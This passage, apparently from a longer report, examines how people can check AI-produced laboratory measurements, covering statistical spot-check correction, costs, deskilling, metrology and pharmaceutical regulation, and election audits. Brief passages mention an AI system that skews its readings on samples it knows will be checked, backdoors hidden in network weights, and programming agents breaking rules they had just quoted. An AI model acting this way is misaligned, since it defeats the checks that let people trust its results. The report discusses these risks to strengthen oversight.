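### Correcting many readings with a few

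Spot checks can also correct an average. Suppose an AI system reads the purity of 10,000 samples and reports a mean of 0.62. People measure another 100 random samples with a reference method and find that the system's readings of those are 0.05 too high on average. The natural correction is 0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues work out when this correction is valid and how uncertain the corrected mean is.

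Write f for the system's reading of a sample and Y for the reference measurement. The estimate is

(mean of f over N unchecked samples) − (mean of f − Y over n checked samples).

If both groups are random samples from the same population, the first term is on average the mean of f, and the second is on average the mean of f minus the mean of Y. Subtracting the second from the first therefore gives, on average, the mean of Y, however inaccurate the AI system is. That mean is the true purity if the reference method is right.

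The variance of a mean is the variance of one value divided by the number of values. The two groups are separate, so their variances add, and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 √(σ²_f / N + σ²_{f−Y} / n).

Here σ_f is the spread of the system's readings, and σ_{f−Y} is the spread of its errors. Suppose these are 0.2 and 0.1. The first term under the root is 0.04 / 10,000 = 0.000004 and the second is 0.01 / 100 = 0.0001, so the interval is 0.57 ± 0.02. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 checks, so another million AI readings would barely reduce it.

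If the true purities also have a spread of 0.2, the 100 reference measurements alone would give an interval of ±0.039, almost twice as wide as the combined method's. People would need to make about 385 reference measurements to match the combined method. The 10,000 uncorrected readings would give 0.62 ± 0.004, a narrow interval around the wrong value.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real data where the true answers were available. The method needed 189 human classifications to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 without the AI readings. It needed 21 field labels instead of 35 to detect deforestation in the Amazon. The proportional reduction was smallest for gene expression, where it needed 764 labels instead of 900. In every application, treating the AI readings as true gave an interval that missed the right answer.

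The correction can fail in several ways, most of which a laboratory can anticipate.

The checked samples may differ from the rest. Suppose the readings are 0.02 too high for oxides and 0.17 too high for phosphates, and that 80 of the 100 checked samples are oxides and the other 20 are phosphates. The average error is then 0.05. If the next batch is half oxides and half phosphates, its average error is 0.095, so subtracting 0.05 leaves the result 0.045 too high on average. People can correct for this by weighting each type by its share of the new batch, and *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops estimators for such shifts. As with the collider's triggers, though, weighting works only if every type has a real chance of being checked (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026)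 tests software that sorts pictures of clothes, some of them rotated by 20 degrees. No number of checks on upright pictures alone was enough to reach the required accuracy, but checking some of both kinds was.

The AI readings may also be too inaccurate to help. If the spread of the errors in the purity example were 0.3, the interval would be ±0.059, wider than the interval from the 100 reference measurements alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the AI readings, which can be zero.

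The formula also assumes that the AI system never learned from the 100 reference measurements. If it did, its errors on those samples will be smaller than its errors elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. A system that knows which samples people will check can produce the same effect on purpose.

Spot checks can also miss rare, large errors. If one reading in a thousand is wildly wrong, 100 checks have a 90% chance of including none, and the calculated interval will be too narrow. The method also corrects only the average error. If half the readings are 0.10 too high and the rest are right, the mean error is 0.05, and subtracting that from a single sample's reading could make a correct reading wrong. So a laboratory that wants to know whether a particular powder is pure has to check that powder directly.

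### What checking costs

In the purity example, suppose a reference measurement costs $200 and an AI reading costs $1. The combined method then costs about $30,000. Reaching the same precision with reference measurements alone would take 385 of them and cost $77,000. The AI readings alone cost $10,000, a third as much as the combined method, but give the wrong answer. A manager who sees only the intervals from these two methods might well choose the AI-only answer, which is cheaper and looks more precise.

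Even careful institutions cut back on checks when the results keep agreeing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues plan to use only one national institute for the next gravitational-wave run, to simplify the procedure and save resources. This is reasonable after three years of agreement, but any later error at that institute would pass to every observatory's power sensors. The gravity-based calibrators could still reveal the error, as long as nobody has adjusted them to match.

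Checks take time and material as well as money. Xu and colleagues recommend that an automated laboratory treat each diagnostic test as an action with its own drawbacks, including the risk of changing the sample. An X-ray beam can damage a delicate crystal, and dissolving a powder to analyse its elements destroys it. Injected signals take up some of an instrument's capacity, although LIGO's continuous ones are so faint and narrow that they hardly affect searches for mergers.

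Relying only on readable methods would reduce sensitivity, as it would have in the Higgs boson measurements. The warhead detector, with its 12 bins, discards most of the detail in a spectrum. This loss matters much less if the learned instrument makes the measurements and the simple one only checks some of them.

A reference method needs people who can carry it out, and they may lose the ability once software does the routine work. The best evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to point out polyps during bowel examinations. They compared examinations that experienced doctors carried out without the software, before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth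 that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

The study was not randomized, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. It also covered only a few months and one kind of examination. But if skill can fade that quickly among doctors who still examined some patients without help, it may fade further in a laboratory where nobody has read a diffraction pattern for years. People who only approve the software's answers don't get the practice they need in finding answers themselves.

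Spot checks can maintain the skill if people do them without seeing the software's answer. A laboratory that makes 59 such checks a month could split them among three crystallographers, each analysing about 20 patterns from scratch. A few blind reference samples among the 59 would show whether the crystallographers are still good enough to serve as the reference.

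## Legal requirements for readings and records people can check

A laboratory that makes spot checks voluntarily can drop them when money is short. In trade and medicine, where a wrong reading can cost a customer money or harm a patient, the law already requires that people be able to check some readings and records.

### Utility meters

*Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires utility meters to have a display that consumers can reach without tools, even if the supplier reads the meter remotely. The number on that display determines the bill.

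The directive also partly meets the checking test. Manufacturers must design meters so that people can test them after installation, and the manual must describe how. A householder can also roughly check an electricity meter by switching off everything except a 2-kilowatt heater, which should add one kilowatt-hour to the reading in half an hour. The directive does much less to meet the tracing test, because the display doesn't have to show how the meter produced the number.

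The EU has since relaxed the display rule. *Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since April 2026, lets gas and electricity meters use a remote display instead of a local one, but keeps the old rule for water and heat meters. Member states must apply the change from 10 October 2028. The result must still be traceable to the meter, and any tampering must leave evidence. The Council of the EU deleted two further points from the European Commission's proposal because they seemed to complicate or even prevent cloud-based smart meters.

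A number on a remote display may pass through more software before the customer sees it. If one company's system produces both the display and the bill, the customer can no longer verify the bill by comparing the two. The heater test would still work, because it starts from a physical event that the customer controls.

### Software inside measuring instruments

The main international guidance on software in measuring instruments is *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). OIML writes model regulations that governments can adopt. The guidance sets out what OIML's committees should put into new or revised model regulations, so it doesn't bind manufacturers directly.

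OIML requires an instrument to display or print its result correctly and to let an inspector see which software version is running. Any intervention in the software must leave evidence. If the software adjusts its parameters during use, an audit trail must record every change. The guidance also defines a "snapshot" of such software, which can include the layout and weights of a neural network. An inspector could use a snapshot to test the network as it was when it produced a disputed reading.

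These provisions help with reading and checking, but they don't guarantee that an instrument passes the tracing test. Examiners must be able to inspect the algorithms, but they may do so by testing the instrument from outside. The guidance also bans hidden or undocumented functions, which is hard to enforce for a trained network. A backdoor is stored in the same weights as everything else the network has learned, so an inspector with a complete copy of the weights could still miss it.

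Inspectors have had little chance to apply these provisions to learned instruments. *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology* (Thiel, 2025) describes AI use in legally controlled measurement as minimal. When it was published, Germany had just begun to let smart-meter systems log possible measurement faults for a person to judge.

### Electronic records in the United States

FDA's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), usually called 21 CFR Part 11, requires companies to be able to produce accurate and complete copies of their records in both "human readable" and electronic form. Companies must also validate their computer systems and keep a time-stamped audit trail in which changes do not obscure earlier entries. All these requirements were still in force in August 2026.

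Part 11 covers records that other FDA rules require or that companies submit to the agency. It doesn't specify what a record of a measurement must contain. A drug company might use a neural network to identify the crystal form of an ingredient, then print a page that names the form, with a date and a signature. Anyone can read the page, and the audit trail can show that nobody edited the record later. But the page contains only the network's conclusion, with no independent evidence that it is right.

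Another US rule, 21 CFR 211.194, fills part of this gap for drug-testing laboratories. They must keep all the data from each test, including graphs, charts and spectra, and a second person must review the original records. If the instrument outputs a spectrum, the two rules together ensure that the reading test is met and preserve material for the other two tests. If a sensor outputs only a classification, the complete record may contain nothing else.

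Part 11 also assumes that a system's users are people. It requires systems to limit access to authorized individuals and to keep an audit trail of what operators do. If an AI agent works through a scientist's account, the trail may attribute the agent's changes to the scientist.

### The European draft on AI in medicines

Annex 11, a general annex on computerised systems, currently governs AI in European medicines manufacturing. Regulators last updated it substantively in 2011, and according to European Pharmaceutical Review it "was never written with machine learning in mind". In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, published a draft annex on AI for consultation. According to GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide*, a draft revision of the documentation chapter released with it emphasizes that documents must be legible in every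 format.

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers models whose use directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It permits only models that have stopped learning and that always give the same output for the same input. Networks like GALAXI's would probably qualify if a drug company used them to approve batches. The A-Lab's original method might not, because its network's answer could vary at random from run to run. The draft also rules out language models for these critical uses, which would exclude an agent like Oak Ridge's plot-inspecting one.

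The draft's rules on test data come closest to the checking test:

- A company must verify the correct answers by a reliable process, such as independent review by several experts or laboratory tests.
- If it splits the test data from a larger pool, the model's developers must never have had access to them.
- It must record how many times it has used the data, which would show an inspector whether a held-out set had worn out.
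- The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company first has to measure how well people do the job.

Most of this checking happens before the model goes into use. Afterwards, the company monitors the model's performance and looks for changes in its input. People may have to review every output if they make the final decision and the company has tested the model less thoroughly.

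For tracing, the draft recommends tools such as heat maps that highlight the features behind a decision, and requires people to review those features. As Žliobaitė argued, such tools seldom show whether a measurement is valid for its purpose, so these provisions only weakly support the tracing test.

Human approval can also fail when every output is readable. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. It was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but a company also used it at a packaging site. Words it relied on, such as "sterile", didn't appear there, and it rated every incident medium or low. Quality staff approved each rating because it looked reasonable. They found the error only when they compared several months of results.

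The draft's future is uncertain. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 public comments on the draft and expected a final text by the end of the year. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027 as the planned date. The agency is also reconsidering the exclusion of language models. In *Good manufacturing practice*, its announcement of a workshop on the subject, EMA asks experts whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient".

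Lifting the exclusion might change little by itself. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that language models fit the draft's other requirements badly. For example, a company can't easily prove that its test data are independent if it doesn't know what the model was trained on.

### Software independence in voting

In 2006 the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a stricter principle for voting systems, which they called software independence. An undetected change or error in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. A software fault that changes the winner must therefore leave evidence that people can find. The voluntary US federal guidelines for voting machines adopted this principle in 2021.

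A machine that stores votes only in its memory does not meet the principle of software independence, because altered software can change the stored votes to match a false total. Paper ballots that voters mark by hand do meet it, because software that miscounts them can't change the marks. Officials can also correct the outcome by counting the paper, without holding the election again, which Rivest and Wack call strong software independence.

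Paper ballots help only if someone looks at them. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random and read them by eye until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they don't find that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. Colorado ran the first regular statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

Suppose the software reports that the winner of a two-candidate race got 60% of the votes. In one common method, the auditors start with the number 1. They multiply it by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 for each ballot that favours the reported winner, and by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for each ballot that favours the other candidate. They stop when the number reaches 20. After 90 ballots for the winner and 60 for the loser, for example, it would be

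1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5.

If the race was a tie, each ballot is equally likely to raise or lower the number, and the average factor is ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 1. A number that starts at 1, never becomes negative and stays at 1 on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The audit will therefore confirm a wrong winner at most 5% of the time. Auditors have to read many more ballots when the race is close, about 15,000 on average if the winner got 51%.

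The audit assumes that the ballots are genuine and record what voters wanted. Some machines print the ballot for the voter, who is supposed to check it. In 2020, University of Michigan researchers reported a mock election in which the machines changed one choice on every printed ballot. Without special prompting, only 6.6% of participants told a poll worker that something was wrong.

### From ballots to powders

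For a laboratory, the principle means that an undetected change or error in the AI system's software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in a reported result. The leftover powder is the closest thing to a paper ballot, since software can't alter it. A laboratory comes close to meeting the principle if it keeps some of every sample and people test a random selection on equipment the AI system can't reach. It can also correct a wrong result by measuring the powder again. The Large Hadron Collider could not remeasure events that its trigger rejected.

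The comparison is limited because diffraction patterns are harder to check than ballots. An auditor can read a ballot without an instrument, and election law defines which marks count as a vote. Interpreting a diffraction pattern requires theory, a database of known crystals and usually software. Leeman and colleagues worked from the A-Lab's published patterns and still disagreed with its team about what many of them showed. Voters also know which candidate they chose, so they can check the ballot before casting it, whereas nobody knows in advance what a new powder contains.

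An election audit also pools evidence from many ballots to support a single conclusion about who won. A laboratory makes a separate claim about each sample, so spot checks on some samples can't confirm the claims about the others.

Few laboratories could avoid software, because a second diffractometer runs on software too. A realistic version of the principle would exclude only software that the AI system wrote or can change.

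### What these rules leave out

None of these rules covers basic research. The EU's directive on measuring instruments covers 12 kinds of instrument, including taximeters and exhaust gas analysers, but not laboratory diffractometers. Part 11 applies only to FDA-regulated records, and Annex 22 only to the manufacture of medicines. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. An automated laboratory that announces a new material could therefore discard its raw data without breaking any of these rules, although its funder or journal might object.

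The rules are also written with tampering by people in mind. Under OIML's guidance, committees should consider the motives of a "defrauder" when they decide how strictly to protect an instrument. The European Medicines Agency asks whether Annex 22 should protect AI systems from tampering, but not how to protect measurements from an AI system. Audit trails and seals could still help, as long as the AI system can't write to them.

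Several recent proposals would extend the rules:

- **Russia.** The standards agency Rosstandart has proposed an interstate standard on AI in metrology, with preliminary support from standards bodies in the BRICS countries, according to Российская газета's *Росстандарт предложил создать международный стандарт ИИ-технологий в метрологии* (2026). It also took the idea to a subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization, as ПРАЙМ's *Росстандарт выступил с инициативой по ИИ в метрологии* (2026) reports.
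- **European Union.** The proposed Biotech Act would require the European Medicines Agency to write guidance on AI for the whole life of a medicine, including pre-clinical research. Parliament and Council were still negotiating it in June 2026.
- **Manufacturing researchers.** The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) calls for ways to calibrate built-in sensors where they are, with traceability to international standards, because operators can't easily remove them.

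None of these proposals comes from a research funder or a journal, and none is specifically about laboratories run by AI. Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded a laboratory AI company, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that it is still unclear how companies should preserve and report AI's part in experiments when they apply to regulators. Cong suggests instructing AI agents to get human approval for any action not listed in the protocol. However, some programming agents have broken rules they had just quoted.

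### The case against new duties

The drug industry argues that regulators should use existing rules first and add requirements only for hazards those rules miss. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), from the industry's international federation, IFPMA, calls the draft Annex 22 very prescriptive and restrictive. It warns that regulators may demand more of software than of the people it replaces, and that different rules in different countries would create uncertainty without helping patients.

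Delaying the use of learned software also has drawbacks. IFPMA gives the example of visually inspecting injectable medicines, where conventional software often rejects good products. Learned software can reduce these false rejections, so a rule that delays its introduction may also delay the release of medicines. Thiel expects that applying the AI Act to measuring instruments would significantly increase costs and paperwork for European industry and strain the bodies that test the instruments.

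A research laboratory would face similar costs. At $200 for each reference measurement, 59 checks a month would cost about $142,000 a year. That would be poor value for a laboratory that only screens for promising materials if other chemists will remake and test the best ones anyway. A uniform duty to keep all raw data would be easy to meet for a powder diffraction laboratory, where a pattern of 9,000 points takes up less than a megabyte, but would have been impossible for the Large Hadron Collider.

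These are good reasons to avoid a single detailed rule for every laboratory, but they don't justify relying on existing rules alone. IFPMA itself warns that human oversight may weaken as people come to accept an AI system's results without checking them thoroughly. If that happens, people will do little checking under a rule that requires only a readable record and a signature.

A narrower duty could avoid most of the cost by covering only laboratories that claim a discovery or whose results other people will rely on for safety. It could require them to keep the raw data and some of the sample where possible, and to state which results people had checked and how. OIML already lets the committee for each kind of instrument decide how much protection that instrument needs. The factors OIML lists include whether someone can repeat the measurement or check it later. A research funder could ask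 the same questions before paying for an automated laboratory.
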